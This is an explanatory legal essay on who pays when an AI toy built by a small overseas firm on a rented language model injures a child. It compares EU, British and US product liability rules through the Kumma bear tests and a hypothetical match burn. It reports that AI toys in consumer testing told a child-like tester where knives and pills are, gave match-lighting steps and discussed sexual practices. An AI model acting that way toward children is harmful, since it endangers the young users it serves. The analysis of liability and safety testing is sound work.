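# Liability for harm from AI devices built by small overseas firms on other companies' models

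## How an AI device reaches a home, and why its maker may not answer for it

Some toys, pendants and household robots now hold conversations using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text and composes a new reply to whatever a person says. The firm selling the device usually rents the model from a much larger company, and may itself be small, foreign and short of money. If the device injures somebody, product liability law determines who has to pay, whether that is the maker or another business that helped supply the product to the buyer.

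Kumma, a teddy bear with a speaker inside, is a well-documented example of such a device. FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold it for 99 dollars and shipped it from China. By default it ran on GPT-4o, a model from the US company OpenAI, though owners could switch to other models through a web page. In November 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the yearly toy-safety survey of the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), reported the results of testing the bear. On GPT-4o, it described where in a house to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. In exchanges lasting up to an hour, it also explained sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones that the tester had not mentioned. On a different model, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step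 instructions for lighting a match. Press coverage often failed to separate the two models' results. The difference matters for liability because a burned child's lawyer would have to establish which company's model had given the instructions.

All of this happened in tests, where researchers asked the questions, at times persistently. The reports on Kumma describe no injured child. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the sexual questions in the same way, and noted that the toys' answers varied between attempts.

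OpenAI cut FoloToy off within days. Its spokesperson told Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, that the developer had violated policies which "apply to every developer using our API", the programming interface that connects other firms' products to OpenAI's models. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales after about a week, but it is unclear whose model Kumma used when it returned. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on the owners' web page, and neither company would say whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Gizmodo found the words "powered by GPT-4o" still on FoloToy's website. The news agency AFP reported in the Malay Mail (28 November 2025) that the same website now named Coze,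 a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. All three accounts may be accurate, because the toy offered a choice of models and the website could have changed between reports.

The bear's behaviour did improve. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that PIRG tested it again that December and got no more lessons about matches or kinks. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that in the group's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, while another company's toy panda explained how to light a match. FoloToy attributed Kumma's improvement partly to new safety rules in its "cloud-based system", which means it could change what the bear would say remotely.

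### From the model to the front door

The chain begins with the model supplier, which develops a model and lets others use it. The device maker then designs the physical product, picks a model and connects the two. When a child speaks to an AI toy, for example, a microphone picks up the voice and the toy sends it over the internet. Software turns the speech into text, the model generates a reply, and other software turns the reply into speech for the toy's speaker. The device maker can also add guardrails, which are instructions and filters that keep the conversation off certain subjects.

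Older talking toys spoke lines that people had written in advance. Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015 also sent a child's voice to a server, but the server only picked the most suitable of several thousand prepared lines. Somebody at the toy company, or working for it, had approved every sentence the doll could say. With a language model, nobody sees the sentence before the child hears it, and the device maker and the model supplier have both influenced it without writing it.

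How much control the supplier keeps depends on how it provides the model. A remote model runs on the supplier's servers, and the device reaches it through an API. The supplier can monitor the traffic, change the model or cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. If the supplier withdraws and the maker has no substitute, the toy stops talking. With an open-weight model, anybody who accepts the licence can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model themselves. A device maker can put the weights on a rented server, or on a chip in the toy if the model is small enough, and can retrain the model as it likes. The supplier then generally cannot shut the model off and may never learn that the toy exists.

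Contracts shift much of the responsibility for children to the firms that deploy the models. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, and referred them to usage policies that require those firms to "keep minors safe". It added that it monitors for violations and offers tools for detecting harmful content. The researchers could not establish whether toymakers were required to use those tools, or whether they used them. A year later R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, complained to the press that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". Buyers cannot easily check even whose model a toy uses. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, named OpenAI and another AI company, Perplexity, only in its fine print, as possible recipients of a child's data. Neither the packaging nor the product page of the Miko 3 robot identified a model.

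The device itself travels by more familiar routes. A container may go to an importer, who sells to shops. A seller may keep stock in a warehouse near its customers, or post each item from the factory. Murray and colleagues put the number of AI toy companies in China at more than 1,500, and in November 2026 a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Much of this kind of trade moves in small parcels. In 2025, US customs officers were handling about 4 million low-value shipments a day, containing all sorts of goods, and such shipments made up 92 percent of all cargo entering the country. When a device arrives this way, there may be no business in the buyer's country that bought it, checked it or put its name on it.

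### The bear case

In a hypothetical case, a firm in Shenzhen with assets of 50,000 euros makes a talking bear that runs on a US company's remote model. The bear tells a six-year-old how to light matches. The child finds a box, follows the steps and is burned. The loss comes to 400,000 euros, including hospital treatment, later care and pain. The harm comes from one spoken answer, and the bear's battery, seams and speaker all work as they should.

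The bear could have reached the family by any of four routes.

| Route | How the bear gets to the child | Businesses in the EU that deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A German importer buys a consignment from the Shenzhen firm and sells it on to shops | The importer and the shops |
| B | The Shenzhen firm keeps stock in a marketplace's EU warehouse and sells through the marketplace's site; the warehouse packs and dispatches each order | The marketplace and its warehouse |
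| C | The buyer orders online and the Shenzhen firm posts the bear from China | Only the carrier, and a marketplace if the buyer used one |
| D | A European retailer has the Shenzhen firm make the bear and sells it under the retailer's own brand | The retailer |

The Shenzhen firm is the obvious defendant on every route except perhaps D, where the family may never have heard of it. But a European or American judgment against the firm is worth little unless somebody can enforce it where the firm keeps its money. Even if the family enforced the judgment and took everything the firm owned, it would get only 50,000 euros, one eighth of its loss. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little to pay what a court would award. At Kumma's price, the firm would need the entire takings from more than four thousand bears to compensate this one child, and a second injured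 child would halve the amount available to the first.

### Carelessness, strict liability and sharing the bill

Whether anyone else in the chain has to pay depends first on the ground of liability. The older ground is negligence, or carelessness. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable business would have done, and so caused the loss. In the bear case, the family would need to find out how the Shenzhen firm tested the bear, what guardrails it installed, and whether a careful toymaker would have done more. Most of the evidence would be in Shenzhen or on the model supplier's servers. The family would also have to prove negligence separately against each defendant. An importer that bought a seemingly ordinary toy, tried it for an hour and heard nothing alarming has a fair chance of persuading a court that it was careful enough.

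Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the defendant was. An importer who tried the bear for an hour would be in the same position as one who never opened the box. The family must still prove that the bear was defective, that the child suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, and the defendant may have defences. The usual argument for the rule is that a business can insure against accidents and spread the cost over its prices, whereas an injured child can do neither. One objection is that it makes people liable for dangers they could not have discovered. This has some force for AI toys, because an importer can cut open a bear to look for loose parts but cannot inspect a model on a server in another country. The reply is that the importer, unlike the family, can refuse to stock the bear or ask for insurance before stocking it.

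When several parties are liable, a court also needs a rule for dividing the loss among them. Suppose the family sues over route A, and the court finds the Shenzhen firm and the German importer both liable, with the firm 70 percent responsible. If each owed only its own share, the importer would pay 120,000 euros. The firm would owe 280,000 but could pay only 50,000, so the family would receive 170,000. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, so the family could collect all 400,000 euros from the importer. The importer would then have recourse, a right to recover from the others who were also liable, but it could get at most 50,000 euros from this firm and would be left at least 350,000 out of pocket. The rule moves the shortfall from the child's family to whichever liable business is still solvent and within reach, so each business on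 the chain has cause to worry about the finances of the others.

### Three bodies of law

In the EU the main instrument is the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), which member states must write into their own law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) says that it makes manufacturers and other operators liable "regardless of fault". It expressly counts software as a product. Where several operators are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, and no contract can limit what they owe the injured person. Member states may neither weaken nor toughen the rules, apart from a few permitted exceptions. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lists others who can be liable in its place, from the importer to, in some circumstances, an online marketplace. According to EUbusiness,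 this is meant to ensure that a victim can always claim from an operator inside the EU. However, the Directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who find nobody liable, or nobody solvent, which would be unnecessary if the list never ran out. Of the four routes, C is the one on which it is most likely to do so.

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs strict liability for defective products. Parliament passed the first part of the Act to implement the EU's 1985 product liability directive and kept it after Brexit. The Act makes three kinds of business strictly liable for a defective product: its producer, a business that presents itself as the producer by putting its own name on the product, and a business that imports it into the United Kingdom to supply it to others. It defines a product as goods or electricity, which Parliament wrote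 without conversational software in mind, and it has no rule like the new Directive's for warehouses. A family can also sue in negligence. Northern Ireland has its own legislation on defective products and, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, has to implement the new Directive by the same date as the member states, so the same bear could fall under different rules in Belfast and in Liverpool.

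For an American buyer, the state matters nearly as much as the sales route, because the United States has no general federal statute on product liability. Claims fall under each state's tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract), which judges have developed case by case and legislatures have amended. Since the 1960s, most states have held commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, and this can include a shop or distributor as well as the manufacturer. A few, including North Carolina and Virginia, never adopted strict liability, so the injured person must prove negligence or breach of warranty. Even in the majority, a claim about a product's design often depends on whether a safer design was feasible, which can be very similar to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Many states have also cut back joint and several liability, so a solvent defendant may owe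 only its own share of the damages. The family in the example above, with its 170,000 euros, would be in a similar position in those states.

### When the new EU rules take effect

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, corrected. Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) calls the original date a typo, but it would have left a one-day gap. The 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a bear that first went on sale on the ninth.

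The date a product was placed on the market determines which rules apply, even if the accident happens years later. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU in the course of business. EU product rules generally apply this to each individual item, regardless of when the model line launched. A bear that the German importer sold to a shop in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if the child unwraps it at Christmas and gets burned in 2029. Both directives allow ten years from that first supply for bringing a claim, so a lawsuit under the 1985 rules could begin as late as December 2036. Courts will therefore apply both regimes for years, possibly to bears from the same factory.

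The member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and many have left it late. By September, three had finished and twelve more had draft legislation under way, according to Drug and Device Law Blog. Germany has since brought the total to at least four. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, scheduled a vote on its bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that day, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria was late. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could still find no government bill.

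Under long-standing case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive that a state has failed to transpose does not by itself create duties for private parties, so an Austrian family could not sue a warehouse company under the Directive alone. Austrian courts would still apply the product liability act of 1988, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, and the family might have a claim against the Austrian state for loss caused by the late transposition. The delay may matter little on route A, since the 1985 directive already made importers liable, but it could decide the case on route B, because the liability of warehouses is new.

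## Whether a model reached over the internet is a product, a service or information

Strict liability applies to products. A business that sells a service, such as surgery or driving lessons, is usually liable for the harm it causes only if it was careless, and a business that publishes information may not be liable even then. A language model on a distant server could fall into any of these categories. It resembles a product because it is a program that a company has developed and supplies for money. But the device maker never receives a copy and pays according to use, as it would for a service. The model's output also resembles information, because it reaches the child as words.

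The model's classification matters less for the businesses that handle the bear itself, since a stuffed toy with a speaker in it is a product under all the laws considered here. They would have to argue that the toy was sound and that something else caused the harm. For the model supplier, which never handled the bear, the classification may decide the case. If the model is a product, the family may have a strict liability claim against a large, solvent company, but if it is only a service, they may have to prove that the company was careless, using testing records they have never seen.

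### How the Directive classes a remote model

Article 4 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines a product as "all movables", roughly everything except land and buildings, and explicitly includes electricity, raw materials and software. The 1985 directive also covered movables and electricity but did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted as a product. The new wording settles that question, although Article 4 does not define software.

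The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, give more detail. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding on their own and cannot override an article. Under recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", whether it is stored on a device, accessed through a network or the cloud, or supplied as a service. The European Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, mentioned only storage on a device and cloud access. Lawmakers added "software-as-a-service", which fairly describes how a toymaker rents a model through an API.

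Recital 13 lists "AI systems" among its examples of software, but not AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A supplier could therefore argue that it provides a bare model and that the Shenzhen firm built the system. This argument looks weak for a remote model, because the supplier is running a working program that takes in a question and returns an answer, often through its own filters, and the recital's list is only illustrative. The argument is better for weights that a supplier merely publishes, because they are a long file of numbers until somebody runs them. Recital 16 states that "digital files as such" are not products, with an exception for files that control machines such as 3D printers. However, the weights largely determine how the finished program behaves, and one reason recital 13 gives for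 covering software is that it can cause damage "through its execution".

The remote model also fits the definition of a related service, a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, because the bear cannot hold a conversation without it. Recital 17's examples include a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking. The Directive does not cover services in general, but lawmakers included related services because they affect a product's safety as much as physical parts do. A related service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control, for instance because the manufacturer connected it or agreed to the connection. Internet access is excluded, so the family could not sue its broadband company under the Directive, although a toy that became dangerous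 whenever the connection dropped could be defective.

The device maker's liability is the same whether the model is software or a related service. In both cases, the model is a component that the firm chose to connect, and the firm is liable if a defect in the model hurts someone. The firm cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after it sold the device, because Article 11 removes that defence for both software and related services while they remain within the manufacturer's control.

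Whether the model is a service or software could affect its supplier's liability because of a gap in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Article 4 lists "a provider of a related service" as a separate kind of economic operator, but Article 8, which sets out who is liable, includes the manufacturer of a defective component and does not mention providers of related services. A supplier whose model was only a service could argue that it manufactures nothing and so is not liable under Article 8. The claimant could answer that the Directive defines components to include related services, so whoever produces the service must be the component's manufacturer. The claimant has an easier answer if the model is software, because recital 13 treats a software developer as a manufacturer.

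Whether a model is a product or a service also matters if someone connects it to the bear without the Shenzhen firm's agreement, as a parent might by rewiring the toy to use another chatbot. Under recital 36, the injured person can then claim against the component's manufacturer only "where the component itself is a product", which excludes a model that is merely a service. Families therefore have good reason to plead that a remote model is software or, failing that, a related service.

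### Whether the bear's answer is only information

Recital 13 also excludes information, which is not "to be considered a product". The recital therefore keeps what a digital file contains outside the strict liability rules, and its examples are media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". The Commission's draft had excluded only source code, which it called "pure information". The broader final wording gives anyone defending the bear a serious argument.

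The defence would argue roughly that the bear only spoke sentences, which the child understood and acted on, and did not cut, shock or choke the child. It would add that if an e-book had contained the same sentences, recital 13 would rule out a strict liability claim over its content, and that it would be odd for liability to arise because the words came out of a speaker.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the 1985 directive, *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because health advice is by its nature a service and the mistake was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object.

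The family would reply that the defect lies in the system that produced the answer. The text of the Directive gives this reply a good deal of support. Recital 13 excludes the content of files, which somebody has written and stored, whereas the bear's answer did not exist until the software ran. Recital 32 refers to the public's legitimate expectation that software will "prevent hazardous product behaviour", and keeps a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour liable for harm that behaviour causes. Recital 17's first example of a related service is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information, and it does harm only when a driver or a vehicle acts on it, yet the lawmakers treated the service that delivers it as a component of a product.

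The bear case also differs from the horseradish case because the bear's instructions for lighting a match were accurate, while the newspaper's tip was wrong. The family complains that a toy sold for small children gave those instructions to a six-year-old, which is a fault in how the toy selects its answers. The Shenzhen firm knew that small children would talk to its bear, whereas a newspaper's publisher cannot tell who will read the paper.

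The difficulty with the family's reply is that almost any bad answer can be redescribed as a failure of the system that gave it. If courts always accepted that redescription, the exclusion would protect e-books and recordings but hardly anything that a computer composes. Suppose the bear found a page about matches in a children's encyclopaedia and read it out word for word. The encyclopaedia's publisher would have supplied only information, but the bear's maker would have supplied a device that selected that page for that child, and a court could reasonably treat the two differently. Toys with prepared lines, such as Hello Barbie, raise another problem. Their makers could argue that the lines are the content of files, which would give them a better defence than the maker of an unscripted toy, even though they had approved every sentence. A court could avoid this result by treating what a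 talking toy says as a characteristic of the toy, whether or not anyone scripted it.

No court has yet ruled on this question under the new Directive. The family seems to have the stronger case when the product is a toy whose whole purpose is to talk to children. An adult who followed a general chatbot's bad advice about a rash would be in a position much closer to the newspaper reader's.

### The mushroom guide and the American cases

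In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their claim for strict liability, or liability without fault, under California law. The court treated a book's paper and binding as a product, but not the ideas and expression inside. It reasoned that judges had developed strict liability for tangible things, and that applying it to ideas and theories might discourage people from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

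The judges distinguished earlier cases in which courts had held publishers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors. They described the charts as highly technical tools, comparable to a compass, and said the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. They also suggested in passing that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might be treated like the charts.

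The bear's lesson on matches and the mushroom guide both gave instructions that somebody followed and was hurt by. But the guide had a human author, and Putnam neither wrote nor edited it. Nobody wrote the bear's sentences, and the businesses that influenced them did so by designing and selling a machine. The guide's readers also chose it themselves and could have checked it against another book, which a six-year-old cannot be expected to do with a toy. The court's worry about discouraging authors has less force here, since no author loses anything if a bear refuses to discuss matches. AI companies can respond to this last point that listeners have a right to receive speech regardless of how it was composed.

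Many American courts look to section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) for a definition of "product". The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts need not follow it. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services do not count, even when provided commercially. A remote model is intangible, so the family would have to argue by analogy. It could point out that the supplier sells the same model to thousands of customers, none of whom can inspect it, much as a factory sells identical kettles. The supplier would say that it sells a service and charges by the word.

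In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-scoring algorithm that New Jersey courts used in deciding whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. The federal appeals court covering New Jersey held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's law, because nobody had distributed it commercially and because information and recommendations are not products. A model sold through an API is distributed commercially, but a court might still decide that it provides information and is therefore not a product.

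More recent decisions have tended to separate an app's design from what people read or hear through it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida accepted in May 2025 that a chatbot app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage, and courts elsewhere need not adopt it. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University describes American courts' treatment of digital technologies as fragmented, citing an online gambling app that courts treated as a product in one state but not in another.

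An American lawyer acting for the child would therefore base the claim on the design of a physical product, arguing that the maker sold a toy for six-year-olds with no working filter on fire and weapons. A court is more likely to let that claim proceed than a complaint that the bear gave dangerous advice, which the maker could answer by citing *Winter*.

### Discs, downloads and servers in British law

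In Britain, the argument is about what counts as "goods" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product to include the components inside another product. British lawyers have usually understood goods to mean physical things. The leading authority is *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), in which a council lost money because a faulty program overcounted its residents. Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the appeal judges, said that a disk with a program on it was goods but the program by itself was not. His remark has remained influential, although the court did not need to decide the point and the case concerned a contract rather than an injury.

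*Consumer rights in digital products*, a report published by the UK government, pointed out that someone who bought a program on a disc had the legal protection given to buyers of goods, while someone who downloaded the same program might not. Parliament dealt with this for consumer contracts in 2015 by creating a separate category of "digital content", but it did not change the definition of "product" in the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

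Some lawyers think the courts could now abandon the distinction. An article from the barristers' chambers Outer Temple, which asks whether the chatbot ChatGPT Health is a product, calls strict adherence to it "increasingly anachronistic". The article relies on *The Software Incubator* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that supplying software electronically could be a sale of goods under the rules on commercial agents. That ruling may support treating downloaded software as a product, but it gives less support for treating a remote model as one. The customers in that case had received a copy of the software and a perpetual licence to use it, which the Court treated as a transfer of ownership, whereas a toymaker renting a model receives neither a copy nor a perpetual licence.

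The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, took the conventional view in its statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026). According to a summary by one of its expert advisers in Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the 1987 Act currently applies only where AI is integrated into a physical product, such as a robot, and pure software is unlikely to count as goods. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the drafters also thought AI supplied as a service would fall outside the Act. The statement does not bind any court, though Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

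The bear is a physical product with AI in it, but it also relies on AI supplied as a service. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) describes the covered cases as those in which AI is "embedded within a tangible product", and a model in an American data centre is not embedded in a bear in any ordinary sense. An importer could therefore argue that the bear it imported was harmless and that the danger came from a service that never passed through customs. The family could answer that it bought a talking bear, and that the Act requires the bear to be as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. The family's reading seems better, since people would not separate a toy's speech from the toy when judging whether it was safe for a child.

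The answer works only against businesses responsible for the bear as a whole. The supplier of the remote model did not make the bear, and if its model is not goods, the supplier has produced nothing to which the Act applies. The family would have to sue the supplier in negligence, and Whittaker reports the drafters' view that developers of general-purpose models are mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. If the Shenzhen firm had instead bought a chip with the same model loaded on it, the chip would be a physical component, and the family could at least argue that the chip's producer was strictly liable. Any such claim would therefore depend on where the model runs, which has no obvious connection with the danger.

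The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, has proposed to remove this difference. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) recorded calls for reform from insurers, industry, consumer groups and lawyers. Its *Product liability* consultation (October 2026) proposed a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems, whether they are supplied on a physical medium or "supplied digitally". It would also treat a product as supplied regardless of how it is delivered. A remote model appears to fall within this wording, which would give a British family much the same starting point as one in the EU. But the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate, and until it does, families in Great Britain have to rely on the 1987 definition.

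### Models that anyone can download

The exemption in Article 2(2) of the Directive could matter a great deal if the Shenzhen firm uses an open-weight model. It covers free and open-source software, but only if somebody develops or supplies it "outside the course of a commercial activity".

Recital 14 describes the first half, which requires that people can see the source code and that the licence lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Some open-weight models come under standard licences of this kind, such as the MIT and Apache licences. Others carry restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits certain uses and obliges companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A licence with such a threshold does not give its freedoms to "anyone". The European Commission took this view in its 2025 guidelines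 on general-purpose models under the AI Act, where it said that licences restricted to research or limited by the number of users do not count as free and open-source. The guidelines concern a different law, but a court interpreting the Directive might well consult them.

A strict court could hold that a model is not open-source even if its licence is permissive, because weights are not source code. Most suppliers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, and many also withhold the training code, so outsiders can run and retrain the model but cannot fully study how it came to behave as it does. The AI Act is less strict and accepts a model as open-source if the licence is free and the supplier publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

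Companies will find it harder to meet the second condition, that the software is supplied outside commercial activity. Under Recital 14, a supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recital presumes that non-profit organisations normally act outside commercial activity, and uploading software to an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. A university that publishes a small model for other researchers is the clearest case for exemption.

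Many open-weight models come from companies that give them away and hope to earn money elsewhere, for example by selling hosting, support or a larger model. The Directive does not expressly address this practice. Under Article 4, though, a product can count as placed on the market even if the business supplying it charges nothing, and recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. A model released to attract customers has a similar purpose. The recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, also treat software as commercial if its maker intends to earn money from it indirectly, such as through a platform that sells other services. On this reading, the exemption would protect few of the large companies that release open-weight models. But the reading is untested, and a supplier could sensibly contest it on the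 grounds that it charges nothing for the weights and that lawmakers wanted to avoid hampering innovation.

A company might be exempt for one customer but not for another. Suppose it publishes a model under a free licence and also sells access to it through an API. The API is a paid supply, so the exemption cannot cover the version on the company's servers, even if a court decides that it covers the downloaded weights.

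If the exemption does apply, then under recital 15 a firm that builds the software into something it sells is still liable for defects in the software, but the software's developer is not, because it never placed anything on the market. In the bear case, the Shenzhen firm would be liable for a model it downloaded for free, and it has only 50,000 euros to cover a loss of 400,000. On route A, the family could claim the rest from the German importer. On route C, where the firm posts the bear directly from China, the exemption could protect the only company in the chain that both contributed to the bear's answer and had the money to compensate the family. The family could still sue that company for negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves intact, but it would have to show that publishing the model was careless.

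## When the model supplier is liable as the maker of a component

The model supplier in the bear case never made, sold or shipped a bear, so even if a court accepts that its model is a product, the family's strict liability claim in the EU depends on treating the supplier as the manufacturer of a component. Article 8(1)(b) of the Product Liability Directive makes such manufacturers liable and leaves the device maker's liability in place. The two companies would be jointly and severally liable, so the family could collect the full 400,000 euros from the supplier.

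### What the family must prove

Under Article 8(1)(b), the model supplier is liable only if the model is defective, its integration into the bear was within the Shenzhen firm's control, and the model's defect made the bear defective. As in any claim under the Directive, the family must also show that the defect caused the burn.

Control is the easiest of these to prove. The European Union's definition covers any component that the device maker connects itself or allows somebody else to connect, so the Shenzhen firm had control once it set up its software to send children's questions to the model, whatever the supplier wanted. Under Recital 18, however, a device maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A toy like Kumma, whose owners could choose among models on a web page, comes close to that limit.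 But a maker that lists particular models on its own page is presenting them as part of the toy, which counts as control under the recital. If parents could instead enter the address of any model they liked in a blank field, the supplier of that model would probably fall outside Article 8(1)(b).

It is harder to show that the model is defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider how the product was presented, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. The bear is intended for small children, but the model's immediate customers are software developers, some of whom need it to explain how matches work, perhaps for a camping guide. The supplier will compare its model to a solvent that cleans engines well, which does not become defective when a toymaker fills a doll with it, although the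 doll does. The family will compare the model to a battery that catches fire in any device, which is defective wherever it is used.

The supplier could also dispute the third condition by arguing that the Shenzhen firm could have blocked the answer with a competent filter, so the missing filter, not the model, made the bear defective. However, Article 8(1)(b) does not require the component to be the only cause of the defect. Article 13 supports this reading, since it does not reduce a defendant's liability to the victim when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. A court could therefore find that a bad model and a missing filter together made the bear defective.

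### The supplier's defence

Even if the family meets all three conditions, the supplier has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the bear's defect is attributable to the bear's design, or to instructions that the Shenzhen firm gave the supplier. The family must prove that the model was defective, so it generally loses if the evidence leaves this unclear, unless one of the Directive's presumptions helps it. If the model was clearly defective, the supplier loses unless it can prove its defence, even when the bear's design may have been to blame.

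The defence comes from the 1985 directive, written when a manufacturer's instructions were usually drawings and specifications. A toymaker now gives many of its instructions in a system prompt, which its software sends to the model along with the child's words. The prompt might tell the model to speak as a cheerful bear, for example. It reaches the supplier's servers, but normally no employee reads it, so it is hard to call it an instruction to the supplier. It makes more sense to treat the prompt as part of the toy's design, which the defence also covers.

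The Directive does not specify whether the defence applies when the defect is only partly due to the finished product's design. Britain's Consumer Protection Act, which has an equivalent defence, requires the defect to be "wholly attributable" to that design or to the instructions of the product's producer. An EU court might well reach the same result, because the Court of Justice interpreted the exemptions in the 1985 directive strictly. If partial attribution were enough, almost any supplier could escape liability by pointing to a filter that the toymaker could have added.

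### Three versions of the bear case

Suppose the model is unsafe for any product used by children because it explains how to light matches whatever a developer tells it about the user's age. If the supplier advertised the model for toys or schools, the family has a strong claim against the supplier. If the supplier sold it for general use, the supplier would argue that the bear was badly designed because the Shenzhen firm picked an unsuitable model. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on what the supplier had told its customers. If the supplier warned in its documentation that the model often ignored instructions about age, the Shenzhen firm took a known risk. If the supplier promised there that developers could make the model suitable for children, and they could not, the defect is in the model. The supplier would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a talking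 toy if, like OpenAI, it had told customers in its policies to keep minors safe.

Suppose the model is sound, but the Shenzhen firm's system prompt tells it to answer every question in full and never refuse. The claim against the supplier will probably fail because the family cannot show that the component was defective. Even if it can, the supplier can rely on Article 11(1)(f). The family could reply that a safe model should keep some limits whatever a customer writes. That argument is persuasive for instructions on making a bomb, but less so for matches, which adults light every day. It is stronger if the prompt said that the user was six, because the model then had the information it needed to refuse. Without that information, the family is left with the Shenzhen firm's 50,000 euros and claims against whichever other businesses are liable in its place.

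In another version, the supplier's terms forbid customers from putting the model in children's toys. Under Article 15, the supplier cannot use this clause to limit or exclude its liability to the injured child. Nor does the clause affect the condition about control, which concerns only the device maker. The clause may still help the supplier as evidence, because it shows how the supplier presented the model and suggests that the toymaker made a design error by using it in a bear.

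The clause would probably help the supplier more if the supplier had enforced it. If the Shenzhen firm had described its product as a customer-service tool, the supplier could plausibly say it had no reason to expect a toy. That would be much less plausible if the supplier had charged the firm for a year while its servers answered thousands of questions about dinosaurs and bedtime. The terms might also require the toymaker to reimburse the supplier, but that promise is worth little from a firm with so few assets.

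### When the model changes after the sale

Suppose the bear was safe when the importer sold it in January, but in June the supplier replaced the model on its server with a version that taught the child to light matches. A defendant normally avoids liability under Article 11(1)(c) by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This rule is reasonable for a toaster that somebody damages after buying it, but it would leave a large gap in liability for products whose behaviour depends on a remote server.

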